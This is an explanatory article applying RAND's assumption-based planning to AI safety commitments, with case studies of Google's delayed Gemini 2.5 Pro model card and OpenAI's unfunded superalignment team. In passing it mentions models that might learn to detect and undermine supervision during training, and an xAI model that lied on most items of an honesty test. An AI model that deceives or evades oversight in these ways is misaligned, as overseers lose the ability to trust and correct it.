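# AI safety plans whose key assumptions failed in practice

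## Assumption-based planning and its terms

An AI safety plan is a published account of how a company or government intends to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence. It depends on things the planners do not control, such as money that someone else has to release or a rival's response. Assumption-based planning (ABP) is a method for finding such dependencies in a written plan while there is still time to act on them. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institution in California, developed it for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They intended it for armies, and later for businesses, but it can be applied to any existing plan. It suits AI safety plans because the people who write them, like the Army's planners, cannot confidently predict the next few years.

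### Why RAND developed it

In 1987, in an exercise called Army 21, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army should fight some thirty years later by extrapolating from trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the usual procedure. Planners collect data on trends and extend them forward, pick out the trends that matter, build from these a "most-likely" future world with perhaps a few variants, and plan for that world. The resulting world is plausible, and the path to it from the present is easy to follow. Planning for it is sensible if it has, say, a 50 percent chance or better of coming about. In very uncertain times, the most likely world may have a far smaller chance than that, and planners who prepare only for it will probably face a world their plan does not fit.

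Others at RAND also had doubts about Army 21. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, called projections over 30 to 40 years "necessarily highly speculative". They wanted the Army to compare contrasting visions of the distant future, but to estimate its actual needs only over the next 10 to 15 years.

In his book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the RAND mathematician James Dewar recalls that he and a colleague, Morlie Levin, began work on the method in 1987 with a single Army problem. The fall of the Berlin Wall two years later made the method much more widely useful. For four decades, American military planners had been reasonably sure who the main enemy would be 10 or 20 years ahead, and were mostly uncertain about means. After 1989 they were also uncertain about ends, even in short-range plans. RAND published the first application of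 the method in 1992 and a general account of it in 1993.

In worst-case planning, an older way of dealing with uncertainty, planners combine every known threat into one scenario and prepare for it. Dewar and colleagues argue that nobody can then tell which precaution answers which threat, so when one threat fades, the planners have to start again to find out what they can drop. Assumption-based planning (ABP) ties each precaution to a particular assumption, so when an assumption changes, planners can see which action to revise.

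### The five steps

Step 1 lists a plan's most important assumptions. The 1993 account defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which an organisation's current operations or plans rest. *A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2002) replaces "assertion" with "a judgment or evaluation" and keeps most of the rest. Neither definition requires an assumption to be true, or even doubtful. The 1993 account deliberately leaves truth out because organisations treat many of their judgments as facts. For example, ABP counts "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because the number depends on indirect measurement, even though the statement sounds like a fact.

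A plan of any size contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and most of them can fail without much harm. In 1993 the term for the rest was "important", meaning that negating the assumption would lead to significant changes in the plan. This is narrower than the everyday sense. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" counted as important, but "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" did not. The Army had spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside allies, but it would operate in much the same way without them. By 2002 the term had become "load-bearing", which is harder to misread. Dewar uses it in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of his book, for the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily rests.

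In step 2, planners use that list and a planning horizon, the furthest date they will consider, to produce a shorter list of assumptions that are also vulnerable, each with the events that could break it. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event would cause it to fail before the horizon. The horizon matters because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time. A plausible event need not be likely, and RAND's method requires planners to ask what could happen rather than what will. RAND's example is the Army's old assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, American voters could have demanded a withdrawal, or the Soviet threat could have disappeared. The Soviet threat did disappear, though few planners would have ranked that as the most likely of the four.

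In Step 3, the planners produce signposts for the vulnerable assumptions. A signpost is an event, or the crossing of a threshold, that clearly shows an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. A good signpost is also hard to fake. The clarity requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the assumption is that the United States, not the United Nations, will act as the world's policeman. One UN peacekeeping mission would not show that the assumption has weakened, and people could still disagree after several, so someone has to decide in advance how many would count.

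Dewar and colleagues take a clearer example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European limit on Soviet gas, set at 35 percent of the market, helped keep prices high. Shell's planners reasoned that a reforming Soviet government might bring an end to the limit. They named in advance the people who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

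Steps 4 and 5 produce actions to take in the current planning cycle. A shaping action is one an organisation takes to control an assumption's vulnerability, usually to keep the assumption from failing. If the planners would welcome the failure, they can instead try to bring it about. In step 4, planners must therefore take the vulnerable assumption and judge which outcome the organisation prefers and how much influence it has.

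A hedging action prepares the organisation for a failure it may be unable to prevent. Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is shaping, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is hedging, because it doesn't make your own car more reliable. Step 5 takes more work than the others because it involves replanning. The planners treat a possible failure as certain, imagine the world in which it has happened, design a response, and pick out the parts that have to begin now. Shell did this for a fall in energy prices. It worked to cut the cost of the Troll platform and declined to buy other oil companies while prices were high. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

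Step 2 depends on the output of Step 1, and the remaining steps (signposts, shaping and hedging) all depend on the output of Step 2. These three do not depend on one another, so planners can work on them in any order or in parallel. However, the signposts may affect when planners should carry out a hedge, though not what it consists of.

An organisation can postpone an action and watch the signpost if a warning is likely to come early enough to complete the action. If no such warning is likely, the action can wait only if the organisation could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise, the action belongs in this year's plan.

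Planners also have to limit the work, because M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten assumptions. RAND's method is to examine each failure separately and to study a combination only where someone can show that it has special effects.

Dewar (2002), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, says that assumption-based planning (ABP) tests and improves an existing plan but cannot produce one from scratch. Iley and Bil (2015), in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, criticise ABP for having no continuous review once planning ends.

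### Finding assumptions nobody wrote down

Implicit assumptions are the most likely to surprise an organisation. Some go unwritten because nobody has noticed them, and others because people would rather not raise them, such as the Army planners' assumption in 1990 that a separate Army would still exist fifteen years later.

One way to find a plan's assumptions is to look at its choices. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since hardly any army would set out to produce the worst. "We will stress offensive operations" is a real choice, and a reader can ask what would have to be true for it to be the right one. For the same reason, a plan without a budget is a poor subject for ABP. When Dewar and colleagues applied the method to an Army list of equipment improvements that ignored cost, they found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything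 that might happen. The list was ready for ABP once cost limits had forced the Army to choose.

Planners can also search for assumptions more mechanically. In 1995 the Army asked RAND to test Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, describes how the team searched the Army's documents for the word "will", which occurs more than 470 times in the main one. They sorted the results into beliefs about the future and actions the Army intended to take, then tried to join each belief to an action with a "therefore". A belief with no matching action usually meant that the Army still had a decision to make. If an action had no stated belief behind it, the team looked for an implicit assumption. For example, the Army wanted better measures to stop soldiers from killing their own side, but gave no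 reason. The RAND team supplied two reasons, that telling friend from foe would become harder on an emptier battlefield and that the public would tolerate fewer such deaths.

The final list had 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones. The Army sent it to its planning staffs, who added about three dozen more, including the assumption that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI.

That addition shows the value of fresh readers. Dewar suggests giving people the list and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. Readers find it hard to resist adding to the list, and he reports that this uncovers some of the most critical implicit assumptions.

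Planning can introduce new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company whose competitor is about to make the same product more cheaply. The company responds by rebuilding its own manufacturing in a novel way. Its plan now depends on unusual equipment arriving on time and, because the project stretches the company's finances, on interest rates staying stable for three years. The original market study included neither assumption because neither mattered until the company chose this strategy. Managers who are enthusiastic about the new factory may never go back to check for assumptions like these.

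Other assumptions were explicit when people drew up a plan, but if the plan succeeds, after some years they become part of standard procedures and office habits. They are then hard to challenge because everyone shares them. ABP's remedy is to go through the steps again, even for a plan that is working. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to rely on the economy continuing to boom. He seemed startled, but on reflection he agreed that they should think through a downturn or two, and the market turned before the company had finished doing so.

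### A promised budget

For example, the director of a city water company might promise a small team $1 million a year for four years to inspect 400 miles of old pipe. The city council votes on the company's budget every year, so the team does not control the money and the director controls it only partly.

In Step 1, the team reads its own plan, which doesn't mention the council. The team plans to buy a $600,000 inspection robot in the first year, a purchase that pays off only over four years of use. The team is therefore assuming that the full sum will arrive every year. This assumption is load-bearing because the team would need a different plan without the money. The team also assumes that the city's maps of its pipes are accurate, but that assumption is not load-bearing because small errors would only delay the crews by some days.

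Step 2 is to identify what could plausibly stop the money within four years. A wet summer could cut water sales. A burst main elsewhere could use up the repair fund. The director could leave, and a successor might not feel bound by the promise. With three more council votes to come after the first, the assumption is vulnerable.

The signposts in Step 3 should be events that the team can observe and that nobody can easily misrepresent. Two examples are a draft budget with less than $1 million on the team's line and a quarter in which the company releases less than $250,000. A councillor's praise for the pipes would not be a good signpost, because councillors can offer it without committing to anything.

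Shaping, in Step 4, means trying to influence the people who control the funding. The team could ask the council to approve all four years at once, or make sure that councillors see inspection results before each vote. Dewar and colleagues give the larger-scale example of an armed service that counts on a certain level of funding and argues for it in Congress during the budget season.

In Step 5, the team imagines that its funding has stopped after one year. It owns an expensive robot and has inspected 100 miles of pipe, but it started with the stretches that were easiest to reach and knows nothing about the oldest ones. Two hedges are easy to identify from this scenario: renting a robot instead of buying one, and inspecting the most dangerous pipe first. Neither hedge makes second-year funding more likely.

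The timing rule separates these precautions from others. If the draft budget comes out four months before the money would stop, the team can wait for it before looking for other work for its staff. But the team can't wait for the draft budget to decide which pipes to inspect first, because by then it will have used up the year.

Some hedges can also make the failure they prepare for more likely. If the team publishes a plan for doing the job at half the price, councillors may conclude that half is enough. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground is the shaping action and backing away to get a head start is a hedge that may provoke the attack. They accept that an organisation may sometimes have to prepare its hedges in secret, or delay them until the shaping has visibly failed.

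### The lead in long-range weapons

Dewar's best-documented example of a discovery that changed a plan dates from 1987, early in the method's history. By Dewar's account, the RAND team found that a proposed Army doctrine depended on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but not guaranteed. After the team pointed this out, the Army changed the doctrine to deal explicitly with the importance of keeping the lead.

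Dewar and colleagues describe closely related work in more detail, though they say it concerned a draft concept dated September 1990. In their more modest wording, the draft assumed that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons and that the weapons would be effective. The two accounts may describe different rounds of the same effort. To show that the draft relied on the weapons, the team had to trace where the concept used them, work out how it would suffer without them, and notice that no passage discussed what to do if they failed.

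An Army workshop then imagined that other countries had acquired ways to defeat precision guidance and stealth. Signposts were fairly easy to find, because armies demonstrate new technology some time before they put it into service, and the usual interval is known. A war in which American long-range weapons plainly failed would be another signpost, but a late one. Because anti-tank weapons had come as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, the authors concluded that some hedging should begin immediately. The main shaping action was to concentrate research spending on keeping the weapons effective. The authors admit that this may look obvious, but ABP's contribution was to show that the Army's doctrine, as well as its equipment, depended on that research.

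By 2002 Dewar thought the assumption was more secure than it had been in 1987, though somewhat less relevant. The episode is evidence that the method can find a hidden dependency and get it written into a plan, but because the lead held, it cannot show that anyone avoided a surprise.

### Frontier developers and safety plans

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies and the governments that oversee them publish several kinds of safety plan. Many developers have a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards the company must have in place. Developers' plans also include public promises of money or computing power for safety research, and corporate structures that give a board authority over the business for the sake of safety. Government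 plans include laws, executive orders and the founding documents of public bodies that test AI models. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that planning in this field relies dangerously on long chains of conditions, all of which have to hold.

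## How a failed assumption differs from a broken promise

When a safety plan goes wrong, the company may have broken its word, as critics often say. But it may instead have changed its mind or made a bad prediction that never mattered to the plan, or something outside its control may have failed. Assumption-based planning is useful in only some of these cases.

### Four kinds of failure

The water company's pipe inspectors, whose director promised them money that the city council votes on each year, can illustrate all four.

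If the council cuts the budget in the second year while the inspectors' plan still depends on the money, that is a failed assumption, even if the director did everything possible to keep the funding. If the council approves the full budget but the director spends the inspectors' share on new offices, that is a broken promise, because the director could have kept it. A director who announces that cracked reservoirs now look more dangerous than old pipes, and moves the money there, has had a change of mind. This also breaks the promise unless the director kept the right to revise it. If the company predicted that the city's population would grow by 5 percent and it shrank instead, the forecast was wrong, but the plan is unaffected because nobody had used the figure to decide which pipes to inspect.

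The inspectors' assumption that they will have the money fails whether the council cuts it, the director misspends it or it goes to the reservoirs, and regardless of whether the director is to blame. The same event can be both a broken promise and a failed assumption, because one party's promise is often another party's assumption. For example, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its own safety researchers was a promise by the company and an assumption in the researchers' plan.

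The remedies differ too. A failed assumption calls for a signpost and a hedge, since punishing the director for the council's vote would not get any pipes inspected. A promise that its maker could have kept needs clear wording, a deadline, someone to check it and a consequence for breaking it. Without clear wording, the other three are of little use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A change of mind calls for early notice and reasons, so that people who relied on the old commitment can adjust. If a forecast was wrong but nothing depended on it, the plan needs no repair.

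Whether a company could have kept a promise is a matter of degree, and anyone who breaks a promise has a motive to blame circumstances. It helps to ask what keeping the promise required from other people. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that Elon Musk's company xAI could have followed without anyone else acting. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. By contrast, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development that it could have kept only by stopping while its rivals carried on.

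AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, proposes a remedy for promises that would hurt a company if it alone kept them. The company should commit to act if it gets assurance that every other frontier developer will do the same, and explain how the others could give that assurance. This makes the assumption about rivals an explicit part of the promise. The site also recommends that companies say which of their statements are plans and which are binding commitments. This would prevent some arguments about broken promises.

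### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. The chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). He called it "experimental" but also Google's most advanced for complex tasks, and did not mention safety tests.

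Google had made at least two relevant promises. Within days, the newsletter Transformer pointed to Google's July 2023 commitment to the White House to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new public release more powerful than the industry's current frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to report publicly on its models' capabilities and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

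*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". On 3 April, Gemini's head of product said the card was delayed because the release was experimental. TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users.

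Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The company wrote that it had run a range of evaluations before release, including the dangerous-capability tests that its safety framework calls for, but it gave no results from those tests. It added results in an expanded version on 28 April, reporting that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.

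Google did not depend on any supplier, government or rival to publish on time, because it controlled the tests, the document and the release date. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might not have finished testing, or it might have adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The model card supports the second explanation, but it is only Google's own account. If testing was unfinished, Google could have delayed the release. If Google had adopted a new policy, it had also changed its mind about when the promise applied, without telling the people relying on it.

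Google called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". Its best defence is that neither promise set a deadline in the passages its critics quote. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. These are remedies for a broken promise, and assumption-based planning has little to add to them.

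PauseAI, the campaign group behind the lawmakers' letter, made a more careful charge in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* than the letter's headlines suggest. It argues that the late model card broke only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but that Google committed an explicit violation by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. The second charge is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unwritten deadline. By late August, Google had told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release.

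Google has since shown that it can publish on time. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a model card, dated 19 February on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. But according to Gallagher, Google had upgraded its Deep Think reasoning mode a week earlier and pointed to its evaluations of an older model, while users appear to have been using the new one.

For governments, the same episode was a failed assumption. Britain and the United States had no law requiring safety reports, and lawmakers relied largely on what companies published voluntarily. Any government that expected to read about a model's dangers by the time the public could use it was wrong in the case of Google's most capable model at the time.

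### What the studies of follow-through measure

The Gemini lapse is a single case, and three projects have tried to measure more generally how well companies keep their promises. They measure different things and treat missing information differently.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the eight broad commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, Google scored 77 and Apple came last with 13.

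The scores in this study are best read as a measure of visible compliance, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company itself by the end of 2024. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with an excellent but undisclosed insider-threat programme therefore scores the same as a company with none. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, and the average was 17 percent, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The method can also inflate scores. The average for watermarking and similar labels on AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models received full marks.

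Silence is much better evidence of failure for the Seoul commitments, because the companies had promised to publish. Sixteen of them agreed to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported on 19 February that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The grades reflect the nonprofit's judgment of the policies' quality as well as whether the policies exist.

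They also describe only one point in time. xAI published a draft full of placeholders by the deadline and a fuller version six months later. Four more companies joined the original 16 signatories, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories still had none by November 2025.

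The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope, because most of its indicators measure the quality of a company's safety practices, whether or not the company promised them. For the summer edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can decline to endorse that call without breaking a promise. Another indicator is whether the company completed the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

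The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach danger thresholds. These appear to be changes of mind, and the Seoul commitments allowed for some of them because signatories could alter their approach as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly.

Many of the explanations companies give for changing their commitments are incomplete. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, a reader of the company's own account of the revision could not tell what had happened to the commitment. For 30 percent, the account did not mention the subject even vaguely. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced,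 compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually. Zhu proposes making companies list each change, since a general justification can leave readers unaware of what they have lost.

None of these projects aims to explain why a company fell short of a commitment. A low score could reflect a broken promise, a failed assumption or a good practice that nobody wrote down.

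### Questions to ask of each case

Five questions help to establish whether an assumption failed and what a planner could have done about it:

1. Was the assumption stated or implied? The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Anyone who treated them as a stopgap was assuming, without having to say so, that regulation would come.
2. Would its failure have changed the plan? If not, the assumption was not load-bearing, and its failure is no more important than a wrong forecast.
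3. What evidence public at the time showed that it was vulnerable?
4. What signpost appeared, and when?
5. What shaping or hedging action was available?

Only evidence that outsiders could have read before an assumption failed can show that they should have expected the failure. In hindsight, it is easy to find the warnings and forget why people were confident. Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025, so nobody could have taken them as a warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the company documents they were based on were already public. A memo leaked afterward or a later interview can still help explain why an assumption failed.

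A government that relied on voluntary safety reports in early 2025 was assuming that companies would publish them by the time of release. This assumption was implied, since the promises set no clear deadline. The government's plan depended on it, because without the reports the government would have needed its own tests or a legal duty to disclose. The assumption had been visibly vulnerable since July 2023, when the White House announced the commitments without any mechanism for monitoring them.

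Two events in February 2025 showed that signing a commitment was weak evidence that a company would publish its safety reports on time. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, and the Midas Project found that most of the Seoul signatories were falling short of their commitments. Neither event proved that Google would do the same.

As a shaping action, the government could have pressed companies to agree on a deadline and a definition of release, as the British lawmakers did five months after the event. As a hedge, it could have arranged for its own testers to see models before the public did. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, so a government seeking such an arrangement with Google had a precedent.

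## The assumption that promised resources will arrive: OpenAI's superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The researchers who joined relied on computing power that other people in the company controlled. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

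### The plan of July 2023

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team and wrote its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the time, developers controlled models' behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Leike and Sutskever argued that this would stop working once models became much smarter than the people rating them, which they thought could happen within the decade. They proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then running it at a very large scale.

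OpenAI did not divide the compute among the stages of the plan, but some stages clearly needed more of it than others:

1. Recruit machine learning researchers and engineers. This took salaries and hardly any compute.
2. Develop a training method for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how models carry over what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. Early experiments could use small models, but the pledge would allow tests on large ones.
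3. Check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Again, modest compute would do for a start.
4. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's methods catch them. This depended on the pledge, because training capable models is expensive.
5. Use these methods to produce the automated alignment researcher. This depended on the pledge too.
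6. Run that researcher on "vast amounts of compute" to align successively more capable systems. This step depended on the pledge most of all.

The team had four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI said a solution had to include evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

Leike and Sutskever named some assumptions that could fail. In a footnote, they warned that models might not generalise well once in use, and that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. Both warnings concern technical assumptions. The announcement doesn't warn that the promised compute might not arrive.

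### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it dedicates 20 percent of the compute "we've secured to date" to "this effort", in the same sentence that introduces the team. Later, it spreads the 20 percent over four years and assigns it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expects "many teams to contribute". Under the second wording, OpenAI could count other teams' compute for related work toward the pledge.

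The phrase "to date" matters even more, because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would then have amounted to 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, the superalignment share would shrink from 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year to 0.2 percent in the fourth.

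"Secured" compute could also mean a stock of chips that runs every year, and a fifth of that stock would supply 20 units a year. Under the most generous reading, the team would get 20 percent of all the compute the company used in each of the four years. That would total 800 units, 40 times as much as under the narrowest reading.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
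|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the company's compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, but some accounts left them out. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like future compute. Even Leike omitted them when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

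On either of the narrower readings, the pledged share of OpenAI's compute would be largest in the first year and almost trivial by the fourth, so the first year was the main test of whether the company was willing to provide it.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

The main account of what the team received is a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside and that the team instead received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

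Researchers who needed more compute between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. According to these sources, the company's leaders routinely refused the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

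The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The same day, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into the company's wider research. About 25 people remained to be reassigned.

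Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development more than theories about how to make later ones safe. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply do not mention the 20 percent.

The company also defended the reorganisation, saying it was better to place the researchers within the broader research division than to keep them isolated. Holmes took this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. The argument has some force, since people who work beside the teams training new models may find it easier to influence them. But it does not address how much compute the researchers should have.

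Kahn's sources had reasons to stay anonymous, including fear for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike's public complaint makes the core of their account credible, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall was, and Kahn gives no figure for what the team received. If OpenAI had meant to provide 5 units a year, the team was due only a little over 4 by the time it closed, so its never coming near 20 does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence, since they came while the team's budget was far below the figure the company had advertised.

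### Later closures and sworn testimony

OpenAI has since closed two more teams with related purposes. In late 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, and ways to reduce them. In early 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created that team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so the closure reveals little about compute for technical research.

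In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified about its closure in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there, and that its mission would be hard to achieve without the kind of work her team and the superalignment team did. The site dates the end of both teams to late 2024, but news reports from the time put the superalignment team's end in May 2024.

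OpenAI's side asked her under cross-examination about the company's need for huge amounts of compute. She replied that commercial products required it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan, by contrast, depended on having a great deal of compute. Her reported testimony did not address the 20 percent pledge.

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found for the company after less than two hours. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury may have decided the case on that basis, so the verdict is poor evidence about how OpenAI treated its safety researchers.

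### Why the compute did not arrive

The unclear terms made it easier for managers to refuse the team's requests for compute, though they don't explain why managers wanted to refuse. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. A manager who turned down a request could believe that the company was still keeping its promise.

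Scarcity is a more natural reason. A company that rations chips every quarter does not have enough for everyone, and each chip given to the superalignment team was unavailable for training or running products. But OpenAI had promised a share of compute it had already secured, so a later shortage could make the promise harder, but not impossible, to keep. Scarcity would be a better excuse if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and suppliers then delivered them late. Kahn's sources, however, describe refusals by executives rather than late deliveries.

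A change of priorities fits more of the evidence. Leike described such a change in his resignation posts, and Campbell described one in court. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike set out an approach centred on testing current models. A company can reasonably decide that such testing does more good than a long-range research programme. If OpenAI decided this, it did so without publicly revising its pledge, and the researchers learned of the change when it refused their requests.

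Kahn's sources also said the team was hurt by losing Sutskever's support. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who returned within days, and Sutskever never resumed work at the company. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the problems grew worse after that month, but a sixth disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

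These accounts are compatible if the shortage began early and worsened after Sutskever left. In that case, competition from products is the most likely original cause, and his departure explains why the team could no longer resist it. If only the five are right, his departure matters much more, because the team may have had enough resources until then. Dated records of the team's requests and allocations would settle this, but OpenAI has not published any.

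Whichever of these explanations is right, the team's assumption failed. OpenAI controlled the chips, so on its part this looks more like a broken promise or an undeclared change of mind than bad luck. In its defence, the four years do not end until July 2027, and the company could still supply the full amount to other teams working on the same problem. If its compute grew as in the example above, the entire 20 units would take less than 1 percent of what it used in the fourth year. But that would be far too late for the researchers who had planned around the compute.

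### Whether AI can do alignment research

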